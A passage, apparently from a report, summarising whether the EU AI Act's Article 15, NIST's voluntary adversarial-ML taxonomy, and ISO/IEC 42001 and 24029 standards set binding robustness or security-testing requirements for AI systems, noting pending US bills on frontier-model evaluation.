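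High-risk systems on the market before these dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so a major repair could bring an older system under Article 15. Article 15 probably wouldn't apply to the security assistant, because its job isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses and, under the Act's recitals, components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components of critical infrastructure.

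NIST's guidance is voluntary. Vassilev and colleagues intend their taxonomy of attacks to inform other standards and future practice guides, so it gives testers a shared vocabulary but does not define a passing result. NIST has also warned that current defences have significant limitations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations*.

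Standards from ISO, the international standards body, are voluntary too, unless a law or contract requires them. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, so a certificate under it doesn't show that a particular model withstood an attack. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers ways to assess the robustness of neural networks.

Bills in the US Congress would set up federal evaluations of the most advanced models, but they have not become law.
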